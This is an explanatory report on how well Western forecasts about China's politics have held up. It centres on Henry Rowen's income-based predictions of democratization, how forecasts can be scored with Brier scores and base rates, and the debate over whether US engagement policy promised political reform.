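# The track record of Western forecasts about China's politics and technology

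## How to judge a forecast about China

For more than thirty years, officials, scholars, investors and journalists in the West have predicted that China would become politically freer, that its economy would come to resemble theirs, that it would copy technology without leading in it, or that the Communist Party would lose power. A forecast counts as Western here if it was published in North America or Europe, whatever the author's origin, so an article by a Chinese dissident in an American magazine qualifies. Many of these forecasts failed and some succeeded. A good number can't be judged because the forecasters never specified what would have to happen, by when, or how sure they were.

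AI policy decisions, such as how tightly to control chip exports or whether to seek agreements with Beijing, depend on forecasts of what China's leaders will do and what its laboratories can achieve. Knowing which kinds of forecast have been accurate in the past helps policymakers judge new ones.

### The Party-state and five dates

China is a Party-state, meaning that the Communist Party directs the government, the courts, the army and the main economic levers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), the Party has 100.3 million members, about 7% of the population, and its leader outranks the government's leader at every level, down to small towns. The armed forces formally serve the Party, not the country. All of the nearly 3,000 delegates to the national legislature come from Party candidate lists. Predicting "more elections" or "stronger courts" is therefore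 not the same as predicting any loss of Party control.

Several dates recur in the forecasts. In 1978 the government began its modernization programme. According to the political scientist Amy Zegart in the Hoover Institution's *Decades of Being Wrong About China Should Teach Us Something* (2019), the programme led to the fastest sustained growth on record and lifted more than 850 million people out of poverty. On June 4, 1989 troops crushed the student-led democracy protests around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. Over the next two years communist governments fell across Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, but China's stayed in power. On December 11, 2001 China became the 143rd member of the World Trade Organization (WTO), fifteen years after it had applied to join the WTO's predecessor, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Background Information on China's Accession to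 the World Trade Organization*.

Xi Jinping took over the Party and its military commission in 2012. On March 11, 2018, the legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish presidential term limits, which were part of a system Deng Xiaoping had enacted in 1982 (InfoNews, *The Latest*, 2018). The same package moved the Party's supremacy from the constitution's preamble into its first article, a change that the campaign group Human Rights in China (2018) considered as consequential as the end of the limits. The presidency carries few powers. The Party leadership matters more, and Xi broke with custom in 2022 by taking a third five-year term as Party leader.

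### Four families of forecast

Forecasters of liberalization expected prosperity, trade and the internet to create a middle class that would demand political freedom. The Stanford economist Henry Rowen predicted that this change would come in about 2015. Forecasters of market convergence expected WTO rules to push the state out of the economy. Believers in an innovation ceiling argued that an authoritarian country could copy technology but not lead in it. A fourth group expected the regime to collapse. The lawyer Gordon Chang predicted in a 2001 book that the Party would fall within about a decade.

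The families of forecasts overlap. Bruce Gilley argued in *China's Democratic Future* that democratic forces would topple the Party, which is both a liberalization forecast and a collapse forecast. Liberalization and convergence forecasts expected too much change, while forecasts of an innovation ceiling underestimated China's capacity. Zegart cites the Nobel laureate Michael Spence's point that an economist after the Second World War would also have underestimated China, expecting African countries to outgrow it because they had more natural resources. In 1960 income per head in the Democratic Republic of Congo was about twice China's, but by 2017 China's was 19 times Congo's.

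Respectable people held these views. James Mann, an American journalist, attacked the liberalization forecast in *The China Fantasy* (2007). According to a review at the USC U.S.-China Institute, he attributed it to "academic China hands", recent administrations of both US parties and prominent journalists. The forecast of collapse had less support in government and more in popular books.

### An outcome, a date and a probability

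To score a forecast, a reader needs an outcome that an outsider can check, a date by which it should happen, and a probability. Pundits rarely supply them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run forecasting tournaments for decades, said in *Edge Master Class 2015* that high-status commentators have learned to look as if they are taking risky positions without doing so.

*What to know about China's plenum as Xi seeks stronger party discipline* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports that Xi is expected to secure a fourth term in about a year. This forecast, which is still open, has a clear enough outcome and a date, the Party congress due in the second half of 2027, but no probability. "Expected" might mean 70% or 98%, and the difference matters to anyone who has to plan for a fight over the succession.

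The forecast "pressure for political reform will build" can't be proved wrong, because the forecaster can say that pressure caused any reform that comes, or that it is still building if none does. The protests that occur in China every year can always be cited as evidence. A testable version would be "By the end of 2015, Freedom House will move China out of its 'Not Free' category (probability 60%)." Freedom House is an American organization that rates every country's political rights and civil liberties each year, and it kept China in that category. Forecasters who predict disaster have a different excuse. The Lowy Institute's *Shambaugh's China disaster scenario examined* quotes an economist who advised colleagues always to predict disaster, because if it doesn't happen, people must have heeded the warning.

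People who agree on vague wording for a forecast may disagree about the odds it implies. Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that his board had agreed in 1951 to call a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. The State Department's chief planner had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked his own colleagues, one had meant 20 to 80 and another 80 to 20.

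Researchers can assess some vague forecasts after the fact by estimating the probabilities they imply, though this is laborious. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) took fourteen published documents on Iran, Iraq, South Africa, Sudan and terrorism, none of them about China. They asked readers what probability each prediction seemed to convey. Separate raters, who had not seen the documents, then judged whether each event had happened. The raters could settle 187 of the 237 predicted events, leaving about a fifth unresolved. The events that did not happen had an average implied probability of 52%.

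There is good evidence that precise percentages make short-range political forecasts more accurate, though some analysts argue that world politics is too complex for numbers and that a percentage only makes a hunch look rigorous. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 888,328 forecasts from a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, with questions on matters such as China's quarterly growth. Accuracy fell consistently when the forecasters' percentages were rounded to the few levels that official phrases allow. However, most forecasts in the tournament looked only one to six months ahead, according to *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), and the difference between 60% and 65% may well mean nothing over twenty years. A rough number is still useful at that range because a forecast without one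 can't be scored.

Much of the China literature can be only partly scored, because it predicts outcomes within a time frame but gives no probabilities. ChinaFile's *A Little Leap Forward* is a 2004 review of Gilley's book by Nicholas Kristof, an American journalist who had reported from Beijing. Kristof listed four outcomes that seemed possible "over the next decade or two": a peaceful transition to democracy, a military coup, upheaval leading to war with Taiwan or the United States, and civil war. He would bet on "quasi democracy" or, a bit less likely, a coup. By 2024, none of the four had happened. One-party rule had continued under a stronger leader, which was not on his list. But Kristof also gave good odds that he and Gilley would both prove completely wrong. A 90% forecast of democracy would deserve a worse score than a 40% forecast, but he gave no figure.

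### Scores, and what to compare them with

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose two people forecast in 2001 that the Party would lose power by 2011, one with a probability of 90% and the other with 10%. It did not, so the outcome is 0:

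- the 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81
- the 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01

If the Party had fallen, the scores would have been reversed. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a forecaster who is unsure does best by admitting it.

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) used a version that adds up the errors for both outcomes, so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern figures. One of the paper's examples applies well to politics. It rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who knew only that frequency would say 30% each time and score 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecaster scored about 0.10, and the lower score is the evidence of skill.

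A single forecast is little evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. If an event given a 25% chance happens, the forecaster may still have been right about the odds. Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* makes this point about a prediction that a newspaper columnist had declared wrong. Over many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, about seven in ten of them happen.

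Brier's 30% is a base rate, meaning how often an event has happened in a set of past cases, called the reference class. Weather forecasters have an obvious reference class, but most of the argument about China is over which one to use, and Kristof alone tried several. Compared with earlier Chinese dynasties, the Party looks corrupt and near its end. Compared with the communist states of Eastern Europe, it looks like a survivor that is likely to fall soon. Kristof preferred the comparison with Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Spain, where dictatorships that delivered growth eventually gave way to elections. Zegart thinks analysts go wrong by looking for patterns at all, because China has always been an exception. This is a fair account of past errors but not very useful advice, since "China is an exception" does not yield any particular forecast, and nobody could have known in 1989 which patterns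 China would break.

The base rate for predictions of collapse is a hazard rate, the probability that a regime in power at the start of a year falls during that year. Small hazards add up over time. An analyst who put the Party's chance of falling at 10% in every year from 2001 to 2025 would have had a squared error of only 0.01 on each annual forecast. But together those forecasts imply a 93% chance that the Party would have fallen by the end of 2025, and that single forecast has a squared error of 0.86. A steady 1% a year implies a 22% chance, with a squared error of 0.05. The twenty-five years are also not independent tests, because China has had one history and its leadership is much the same from one year to the next. This is the main reason to look at other countries as well.

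### Area expertise and structural models

Area expertise is knowledge of one country drawn from its language, documents, institutions and people. A structural model bases its forecast on patterns across many countries, on trends or on incentives, and uses little detail about the country itself. American political scientists argued over the two approaches in the 1990s, in what they called the area studies wars. Pepinsky (2022), in *Area Studies and Comparative Politics*, recalls a general sense among older scholars that the modellers won. During the debate, Bates asked in *Area Studies and the Discipline* why anyone should have to choose between them.

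Structural models come in several kinds. A regression estimates how democracy varies with income across many countries, then uses China's income to predict its level of democracy. A base rate is how often regimes of a given type have fallen. A trend line extends only China's own past data, such as its growth rate. Incentive arguments start from what a ruler who wants to keep power would do, sometimes with game theory and often without data.

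Area experts work from documents, fieldwork and contacts among the elite. During the Cold War, analysts with no sources inside the leadership studied the wording of the *People's Daily*, official photographs and seating plans, a craft known as Pekingology. In the Lowy Institute's *Decoding Xi's China*, the historian Stefan Messingschlager describes its revival. He credits Cold War Pekingologists with predicting the split between China and the Soviet Union. US administrations nevertheless kept treating the two as one camp until Nixon, so a correct forecast did not guarantee that anyone would act on it.

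Fieldwork in China depends on partner institutions and personal connections there, as *Doing Fieldwork in China During and Beyond the Covid-19 Pandemic* stresses, which gives those hosts some say over what a visitor sees. Elite contacts can mislead more directly. Kristof passed on reports that Zeng Qinghong, then a rising Party leader, had told friends he would consider tolerating independent parties, but no such change followed. Access has since worsened. Under Xi, even Party members struggle to understand why the leadership makes its decisions, according to the Government of Canada's *Reading China from afar*, which recommends relying on sources outside China with periodic visits.

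The distinction applies to arguments more than to people. Kristof knew Beijing well and tested its censors by posting in Chinese chat rooms, but he based his forecast of democracy mainly on a comparison with Taiwan and South Korea. When an expert's forecast fails, it helps to ask which part of the reasoning was wrong.

### Why the famous misses are a poor sample

Kristof wrote that China-watchers have "a deplorable record", and Zegart that Americans have got China wrong more often than right, but neither counted the forecasts. Muehlhauser finds the same habit in arguments about long-range forecasting generally, where optimists list a few accurate predictions and sceptics list a few failed ones. Failed forecasts about China are easier to find because books predicting collapse or democracy get reviewed and later mocked, while predictions that things will go on much as before rarely become books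 or get attention. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the failures, because nobody knows how many forecasts were made.

Mann's book contains the best-known exception. He asked what would follow if, in twenty-five or thirty years, a richer and more powerful China still had a one-party regime that repressed dissent. A reviewer at the Hoover Institution wrote that those who could foresee this were "in the overwhelming minority". So far events have gone that way, and Bill Bishop, in his China newsletter Sinocism, later called the book the most prescient American work on the country this century (*James Mann And His Prescient Book “The China Fantasy”*). One of Bishop's readers objected that Mann had merely outlined one of three scenarios. The objection has some force, because Mann posed a "what if" and gave no probability. The twenty-five to thirty years he gave also do not end until the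 2030s.

Forecasters seldom have their old predictions assessed. Yan Xuetong, a Chinese scholar of international relations and so outside the Western record, is an exception. The East is Read's *Yan Xuetong* reports that colleagues met at Tsinghua University in Beijing in January 2024 to assess predictions he had made a decade earlier, and that Yan then reviewed the results himself. He did well, but a forecaster with poor results would have had less reason to arrange such a review.

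## The prediction that rising income would bring political freedom

Henry Rowen's forecasts are easier to score than most in the China literature because he specified an outcome, a date and an independent measure. In *The Short March*, published in *The National Interest* in 1996, he predicted that China would become a democracy "around the year 2015", with Freedom House's yearly ratings as the measure.

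The reasoning came from modernization theory, which the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset set out in 1959. It holds that economic development prepares a society for democracy because richer and better educated people are harder to fool and can organize more easily. Many Western commentators took some form of it for granted. In 1998, for example, the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman wrote that once China's 900 million villagers had phones, it would "inevitably become a more open country" (Ang 2018, *Autocracy With Chinese Characteristics*). Rowen went further than most and calculated the year in which China would become a democracy.

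### How the model gives a year

Rowen (2001), in *The Growth of Freedoms in China*, set out the calculation in most detail. He began by projecting China's income per person in international dollars. As Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2026) explains, this is a hypothetical currency: one international dollar buys in any country what one US dollar buys in the United States. He took $1,750 per person for 1990 and assumed growth of 4.5% a year. That was a cautious rate, since the average over the previous two decades had been 6%. Thirty years of it gives

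1,750 × 1.045³⁰ ≈ 6,550

He rounded this to $6,500 in 1990 prices, or about $7,500 in 1998 prices.

Next he looked for an income above which no country had a repressive government. In 1998, 31 countries had incomes above $7,500 per person, excluding those that depended on oil and other raw materials. Freedom House rated 28 of them Free, three (Colombia, Mexico and Singapore) Partly Free, and none Not Free. By this reasoning, China would be at least Partly Free by 2020 if it reached $7,500 that year.

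Rowen conceded that no strong theory supported the link from income to freedom, which he called "a strong empirical observation". He also recognized that readers might find the exercise too mechanical, and he spent most of the paper on changes inside China. In 1998 only 53.7% of the national legislature approved the chief prosecutor's annual report. Villagers had directly elected more than 60% of nearly a million village committees. Publishers brought out over 130,000 titles that year, more than censors could read before printing. He concluded that a totalitarian regime that seriously adopts market reforms "loses control of the organs of information".

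In the same paper, he reported contrary evidence, including the jailing of Falun Gong members without trial, the closure of 127 Shanghai internet cafés and new monitoring devices at internet providers. He expected periods of repression within a trend toward greater political freedom, as in Taiwan. China's income per person in 1998, about $3,000, matched Taiwan's in the mid-1970s, when Taiwan's Freedom House rating was equivalent to 25 on a scale of 0 to 100. By 2000 Taiwan's rating was 92, and it had voted out the party that had ruled since 1949.

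### Dates that moved

Rowen's predicted date moved from 2015 to 2020 between the 1996 and 2001 versions of his forecast. He explained that Lawrence Lau, a Stanford colleague, had told him his original income figure for 1990, $1,950, was too high. Rowen noted that the threshold might seem to be receding by a year every year, but attributed the change to this correction alone. At 4.5% growth, however, a starting income 10% lower delays any given target by only about two and a half years, so some other change in the calculation must account for the rest.

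Rowen's *When Will the Chinese People Be Free?* (2007) returned to 2015 as the year by which China would be Partly Free and added a bolder forecast, that it would be Free by 2025. An abridged reprint, *China is Moving Towards Democracy* (2010), gives the figures behind the forecast. Income had reached $6,000 after a decade of 8.5% growth. Rowen assumed growth of 7% a year until 2015, which would raise income to $10,000, and then 5% a year, which he said would raise it to roughly $14,000 by 2025. (Ten years at 5% would give about $16,000.) The forecast also depended on education. Chinese adults over 25 averaged 5.74 years of schooling in 2000, and he projected almost eight by 2025.

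Rowen's prediction also changed. In the 1996 article he forecast a democracy. In a short version of the argument from the Hoover Institution, he projected that China's rating in 2015 would be like Taiwan's in 1984, 33 out of 100 and "on the verge of becoming much higher". In 2007 he described his original forecast as one of Partly Free, a category in which Singapore has stayed under one dominant party. The fairest test is this weaker claim, which also proved wrong.

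| Forecast | Outcome | Deadline | Freedom House rating at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowen, 1996 | At least Partly Free | 2015 | Not Free |
| Rowen, 2001 | At least Partly Free | 2020 | Not Free |
| Rowen, 2007 | Partly Free | 2015 | Not Free |
| Rowen, 2007 | Free | 2025 | Not Free |

In a later essay for the Hoover Institution, Rowen dropped his forecast of smooth change and wrote that "big discontinuities" were likely before 2020. He also reported that Deng Xiaoping had told George Shultz, then US secretary of state, in 1988 that China would become a democracy in fifty years. Rowen thought Deng might have meant "Forget about it."

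### The income came early

The forecast did well on income. Statistics Times' *China GDP per capita* (2026) gives the World Bank's figures for income per person in 2021 international dollars. US prices rose by roughly 60% between 1998 and 2021, so Rowen's $7,500 is about $12,000 in 2021 dollars. China passed that level in 2012, eight years ahead of the 2001 schedule. The 1996 article's threshold was $8,000 in 1995 prices, or about $13,000 in 2021 dollars, which China reached in about 2013.

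| Period | Growth per person a year, as Rowen assumed | Actual growth, from World Bank data |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 to 2020 | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| 2006 to 2015 | 7% | 8.6% |
| 2015 to 2024 | 5% | 5.4% |

The forecast in the last row is impressive, and it was made eight years before the period began. By 2024 income per person was $23,846, about twice his threshold.

Politically, nothing of the kind happened. Freedom House gave China the same marks every year from 2002 to 2011, on a scale where 7 is worst: 7 for political rights and 6 for civil liberties. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), which covers 2025, gives it 9 points out of 100. The score for political rights is minus 2 out of 40. China earns a single point there, for its efforts against corruption, and loses three because the government is deliberately changing the ethnic make-up of minority regions such as Xinjiang. (The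 9 can't be compared with Rowen's figures for Taiwan, which he converted from the older ratings.)

Rowen gave no probabilities, so his forecasts have no Brier score, but he called the 1996 forecast "a good bet". If that meant 70%, each missed deadline has a squared error of 0.49, about double the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. However, the four forecasts essentially repeat one prediction, so they are not independent tests.

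Most of the signs of change that Rowen relied on have reversed. In 2023 the legislature that had embarrassed the chief prosecutor gave Xi Jinping a third term as president with no votes against him. Independent candidates in village elections face intimidation, fraud and sometimes detention, according to Freedom House. The state blocks thousands of websites, and at least 50 journalists were in prison in December 2025. Markets did create commercial newspapers and private internet companies, as Rowen predicted, but the next step in his argument failed because commercial media proved compatible with state control. Companies verify their users' identities and police their conversations for the state. In 2001 Rowen foresaw the tools of control, including software for tracing dissidents' contacts, but he expected businesses' need for privacy to limit their effect.

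The forecast failed partly for reasons that are not specific to China. By Freedom House's count, global freedom declined every year from 2006 through 2025, when 54 countries deteriorated and 35 improved. Rowen's evidence for the 2007 forecast, as quoted in a *Chicago Tribune* column, was that every country with incomes above $8,000, except oil states, was at least Partly Free in 2005. That year came at the end of a long democratic expansion, and the forecast assumed that those conditions would last.

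### What 31 rich countries can and cannot show

Most of the 31 countries above Rowen's income line in 1998 had been democracies for decades. They weren't dictatorships when they reached it, so they are weak evidence about what happens when a dictatorship gets rich. Countries that approached the line under authoritarian rule are more useful cases. Rowen named six that became democracies at about that income: Spain, Portugal, Chile, Argentina, Taiwan and South Korea.

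Six out of six is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if 39% of dictatorships reaching this income stayed dictatorships, six chosen at random would all have democratized about one time in twenty (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). These six are also not a random sample, because he listed them for having democratized.

Rowen also excluded oil states, which are rich and repressive, from the reference class because their money comes from exports of raw materials. The exclusion is reasonable, but it implies that income alone doesn't bring political freedom and that it matters who controls the money. In China the Party controls a good deal of it. Gilley (2019), in *The Young and the Restless*, observes that no Chinese firm can grow large "without becoming an accessory to the Party". A forecaster who considered this in 1996 might have asked whether China belonged with South Korea or, in this respect, with the oil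 states.

### Does income create democracies or preserve them?

The most influential challenge to modernization theory was published before two of the three main versions of Rowen's prediction. In *Modernization*, Przeworski and Limongi (1997) studied 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. They asked whether rich countries tend to be democracies because dictatorships become more likely to democratize as they grow richer, or because democracies, which may arise at any income for many reasons, survive better in rich countries. They found evidence for the second explanation and none for the first. Przeworski later restated the result for 1946 to 1999.

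A little arithmetic shows how survival alone can produce the pattern Rowen saw. Suppose that a dictatorship has a 2% chance of becoming a democracy each year, whether it is rich or poor. Suppose also that a poor democracy has a 6% chance of collapsing each year and a rich one 0.1%. If this goes on long enough, the share of democracies settles at p/(p + q), where p is the yearly chance of becoming a democracy and q the yearly chance of ceasing to be one:

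- among poor countries, 0.02/(0.02 + 0.06) = 25%
- among rich countries, 0.02/(0.02 + 0.001) ≈ 95%

In this invented example, getting richer does not affect a dictatorship's chance of becoming a democracy. Yet someone comparing countries in a single year would see that nearly all the rich ones were democracies and might wrongly conclude that wealth brings democracy. The same mistake is possible with real data.

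Rowen seems to have misapplied this research. He cited work by Przeworski and colleagues for the claim that democracy becomes "impregnable" at about $8,000. That finding is about how safe an existing democracy is, so it helps predict whether a democratic China would last, but not when China would become democratic.

### Comparing a country with its own past

Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson and colleagues (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, raised a different problem. A correlation across countries can appear because democracy makes countries richer, or because some older cause made them both rich and democratic. The standard way to deal with the older cause is to add country fixed effects to the regression. In simplified form:

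democracy(i, t) = α · democracy(i, t−1) + γ · income(i, t−1) + δ(i) + μ(t) + error

Here i is a country and t a period. The term δ(i) is a constant for each country that accounts for whatever doesn't change about it, such as its geography or colonial past. The term μ(t) accounts for worldwide changes, such as the fall of communism. With these held fixed, γ measures whether a country becomes more democratic when it grows richer.

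Sweden was rich and free throughout the period, and Chad was poor and unfree throughout, so comparing the two suggests a strong link between income and freedom. Comparing each country with its own past can't show whether one exists, because freedom didn't change in either. When Acemoglu and his co-authors compared many countries with their own pasts, the link between income and democracy disappeared. They suggest that events centuries ago set some societies on a path to both prosperity and democracy, and others on a path to neither.

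Forecasting China's politics requires comparing the same country at different income levels. Forecasters needed to know what would happen to one country as its income rose from $1,750 to $7,500, not whether a typical rich country is freer than a typical poor one.

Rowen knew of this argument by 2007 and quoted it as one of three possible explanations for the correlation. He still concluded that authoritarian rulers in growing economies could delay limited government but not prevent it. His best reason for discounting the lack of a link was a study of over 100 countries by the Harvard economist Robert Barro, which found that political change trails economic change by about two decades. If Barro was right, China's low rating in 2007 reflected the much poorer China of the late 1980s.

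The sceptics disagree about whether high income helps democracies survive. Przeworski and Limongi found that it does. In *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*, Acemoglu and his co-authors found that high income neither turns dictatorships into democracies nor keeps democracies from falling back into dictatorship.

### The defence of modernization theory

Boix and Stokes (2003) wrote that Przeworski and Limongi's article had hit their field "like a bolt of lightning", but they thought its conclusion was wrong. Their main objection was that the data started in 1950, when many of the countries that development had made democratic were already democracies and so could not appear as dictatorships that changed. The rich dictatorships that remained were unusual and had special reasons for lasting. When Boix and Stokes extended the data back into the nineteenth century, they found that rising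 income did make a transition to democracy more likely.

They also looked at how soon dictatorships became democracies after passing $4,115 per person, one of the income levels that Przeworski and Limongi had used. Greece passed it in 1970 and became a democracy in 1974. Portugal took two years, South Korea three and Poland four. Chile is harder to classify because it passed that level twice and democratized only after the second time. In the World Bank's current units, that income is roughly $9,000 to $10,000, which China passed around 2009. China has not democratized in the sixteen years since.

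Daniel Treisman's reply, in *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* (2015), bears more directly on China. He found that higher income does go with more democracy, but over ten to twenty years. In the short run, growth helps a dictator stay in office. A breakthrough tends to come after the dictator leaves, when a reform-minded successor takes over a society that has become rich and educated. A regression that predicts democracy only a few years ahead would miss this.

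China has changed leaders twice since Rowen first wrote, and each change was a chance for political reform. Hu Jintao became Party leader in 2002, when income per person was $4,744, and Xi Jinping in 2012, when it was $12,218. Xi took over just as China crossed Rowen's income threshold, but he turned out to be the opposite of a reformer. On Treisman's account, one such case doesn't refute the prediction, because higher income only makes democratization more likely. Xi has delayed the next test by staying in power.

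Economists and political scientists still disagree about whether rising income leads to democracy. Their answers depend on whether they measure democracy on a scale or as a yes-or-no matter, how far back their data go, and whether they allow the effect to differ between rich and poor countries. A reader in 2007 could reasonably have believed that rising income helps, but the evidence never supported predicting the year a country would become democratic.

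### Chin's replication

If modernization theory is defensible, Rowen may have misapplied it. *The Longest March* (Chin, 2018) tested this by replicating Rowen's forecasting model and found that even a classical modernization model predicts democracy in China no earlier than 2030 to 2035. Chin also saw good reasons to expect a much longer wait.

Chin's earliest date is fifteen to twenty years later than the "around 2015" in Rowen's 1996 article, and five to ten years later than Rowen's 2007 forecast of a Free China. This counts against Rowen's dates but less against modernization theory, which on Chin's reading never implied that China should be democratic by now.

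There are two reasons for caution about Chin's forecast. He published it in 2018, after the first deadline had passed and in the month when China abolished presidential term limits, so he already knew that the earlier prediction had put democratization too soon. Also, only democratization before 2030 could prove "not before 2030" wrong, so the forecast would be consistent with another century of Party rule.

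Some people had questioned the predicted dates much earlier. Pei (2007), in *How Will China Democratize?*, replied to Rowen in the same issue of the *Journal of Democracy* that it might be premature to name a year, and that people should not underrate the Party's skill at keeping power. Herscovitch (2015), writing for an Australian think tank, argued that the Party could make enough reforms to hold off popular dissatisfaction without allowing any challenge to its rule. Ang made a similar argument three years later, that the Party had reformed its bureaucracy instead of democratizing. Pei's and Herscovitch's forecasts were better than Rowen's but vaguer. Pei advised asking how China would democratize rather than when, which would have produced no forecast that anyone could score.

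Other forecasts continued to set income thresholds for democracy. *Five ways China could become a democracy*, reposted by Hot Air in 2013, argued that few dictatorships outside the oil states survive above an income of $6,000 per person. It placed China, at $9,100, already well inside a "zone of democratic transition". China's income per person has since risen by more than four-fifths.

### What would count against the theory now

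Modernization theory comes in versions of very different strength, and China's record bears on each differently.

Rowen's model makes the prediction a strict rule that no country without oil wealth is Not Free above a certain income. China has been a clear exception since 2012, which is enough to refute the rule. A new exemption for Party-states could make the rule fit the evidence, but it would then make no prediction about China.

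A looser version of the prediction holds that rising income raises the yearly chance of a transition. China alone is a weak test of this. If income had raised its chance to 5% a year, the Party would still have had about an even chance of lasting the thirteen years from 2012 to 2025 (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51). If income made no difference and the chance was 1% a year, the Party would have had an 88% chance of lasting that long. Its survival is less than twice as likely in the second case as in the first, so it is only modest evidence for the sceptics. Gilley, who in 2019 was still forecasting a transition by 2030, conceded that analysts with large datasets were right to think the regime's survival far more likely.

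The delayed version of the prediction has not yet been properly tested. Barro's two decades, counted from 2012, end in 2032, and Chin's window opens in 2030. If Xi takes a fourth term as Party leader in 2027, it would run until 2032, so the change of leader that Treisman's argument depends on may fall in the same years. A suitable forecast to score would be that Freedom House will have rated China at least Partly Free by the end of 2035. Anyone who still thinks China is merely late should put this well above 50%. Someone who believes that income makes no difference to dictatorships should give only the base rate, which at 2% a year comes to about 17% over the nine years from 2027 to 2035. If, at the end of 2035, China is twice as rich as Rowen's threshold, has changed its leader and is still rated Not Free, the delayed version would be very hard to defend.

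## The claim that trade and contact would open China's politics

Rowen's income model relied on a correlation with no strong theory behind it. American officials who defended trade with China made a causal argument that trade, travel and the internet would make people less dependent on the state, and that these people would come to expect a say in government. This became the best-known argument for engagement, the US policy from the 1990s to about 2017 of dealing with China through trade, diplomacy and exchange.

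In Axios' *Jim Mann details why "engagement" with China failed*, James Mann, who wrote *The China Fantasy*, recalls that President George H. W. Bush used "engagement" after the 1989 crackdown to mean only that he would keep talking to Chinese leaders. Under Bill Clinton, the word also came to mean opening up China's political system. Mann says Clinton needed that argument to persuade Congress to renew China's trade benefits.

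### From trade to political reform

Clinton (2000), in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, gave the fullest version. He wanted Congress to grant China permanent normal trade relations, the terms that other WTO members already had. His argument had four steps:

1. WTO rules would expose state-owned firms to competition, and workers would leave them faster. The government would no longer be "everyone's employer, landlord, shopkeeper, and nanny", so it would have fewer ways to control people.
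2. Cheaper phones and computers would spread information. Internet addresses in China had risen from 2 million to 9 million in a year, and Clinton compared censoring the internet to trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall".
3. People who could pursue their own ambitions would "demand a greater say".
4. The Party would have to decide about political reform sooner, and would have stronger reasons to choose it.

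George W. Bush made the same argument after he took office. In *Remarks to the Los Angeles World Affairs Council in Los Angeles, California* (2001), he said that free trade had already enlarged the part of China's economy outside the state and given people access to uncensored information.

Each of the four steps sounds reasonable, but the conclusion can still be doubtful. If each had an 80% chance of happening once the previous one had, the chance of all four would be 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%. Officials never gave such numbers, so nobody can tell how much they took this into account.

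### Did officials make a forecast?

In 2018 Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, two former Obama administration officials who later ran China policy under Joe Biden, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that both parties had trusted in America's power to "mold China to the United States' liking". They wanted Washington to abandon the idea that a freer economy would lead to freer politics. ChinaFile's *Is American Policy toward China Due for a ‘Reckoning’?* collected replies to their article from China specialists.

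Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, thinks such accounts are caricatures. In *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* (2019), he accepts that officials expected Chinese people to want more choice in how they lived and a more responsive government. But in his reading, they did not think the Party was bound to allow more freedom of speech, press and association. That depended on the Party's own interests and on outside pressure, and in practice human rights were a low priority for Washington.

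Neil Thomas reached a similar conclusion in MacroPolo's *Matters of Record* (2019), after examining Clinton's four main speeches on China, his seven national security strategies and his memoir. Promoting democracy was one of the strategies' three themes, but Clinton's administration applied it mainly to Russia, Central and Eastern Europe and smaller countries in Africa and Asia. On China, the strategies called for progress on human rights but did not mention democratization. Thomas believes critics rely too much on the March 2000 speech, in which Clinton may have played up freedom to win over a sceptical Congress.

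Both sides can quote officials in support of their view. Clinton (1997), in *The President's News Conference*, was answering a reporter who had asked whether engagement had failed on human rights. Bush (2001), in *Remarks to the Council of the Americas Conference*, was seeking authority from Congress to negotiate trade agreements. In a 2005 speech, Robert Zoellick, Bush's deputy secretary of state, urged China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in world affairs. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, covered the speech, as did AFP's *US Wants To Boost China's International Role* (2005). Johnston quotes the other three statements in the table.

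| Speaker and date | Prediction | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton, January 1997 | Liberty will grow: "I just think it's inevitable" | None |
| Madeleine Albright, secretary of state, June 1997 | Openness "strengthens the demand for the rule of law" | Progress is "by no means inevitable" |
| Samuel Berger, national security adviser, October 1997 | Trade makes it harder to suppress ideas | Trade is "not an adequate human rights policy" |
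| George W. Bush, candidate, November 1999 | "Habits of liberty create expectations of democracy" | "There are no guarantees" |
| Clinton, March 2000 | Innovation and political empowerment "will inevitably go hand in hand" | WTO entry "doesn't guarantee" political reform |
| Bush, May 2001 | Societies that open to trade "will open to democracy within their borders" | "Not always immediately and not always smoothly" |
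| Zoellick, September 2005 | "Closed politics cannot be a permanent feature of Chinese society" | None on politics; on China's "peaceful rise", no country "will bet their future on it" |

Johnston is right that officials often hedged and that critics tend to leave the hedges out. In June 1998, for example, Clinton (1998) called free political speech a precondition for any modern state and predicted that "in the end, the Chinese will agree". But he also said that month, as Thomas notes, that trade alone would not inevitably bring greater freedom.

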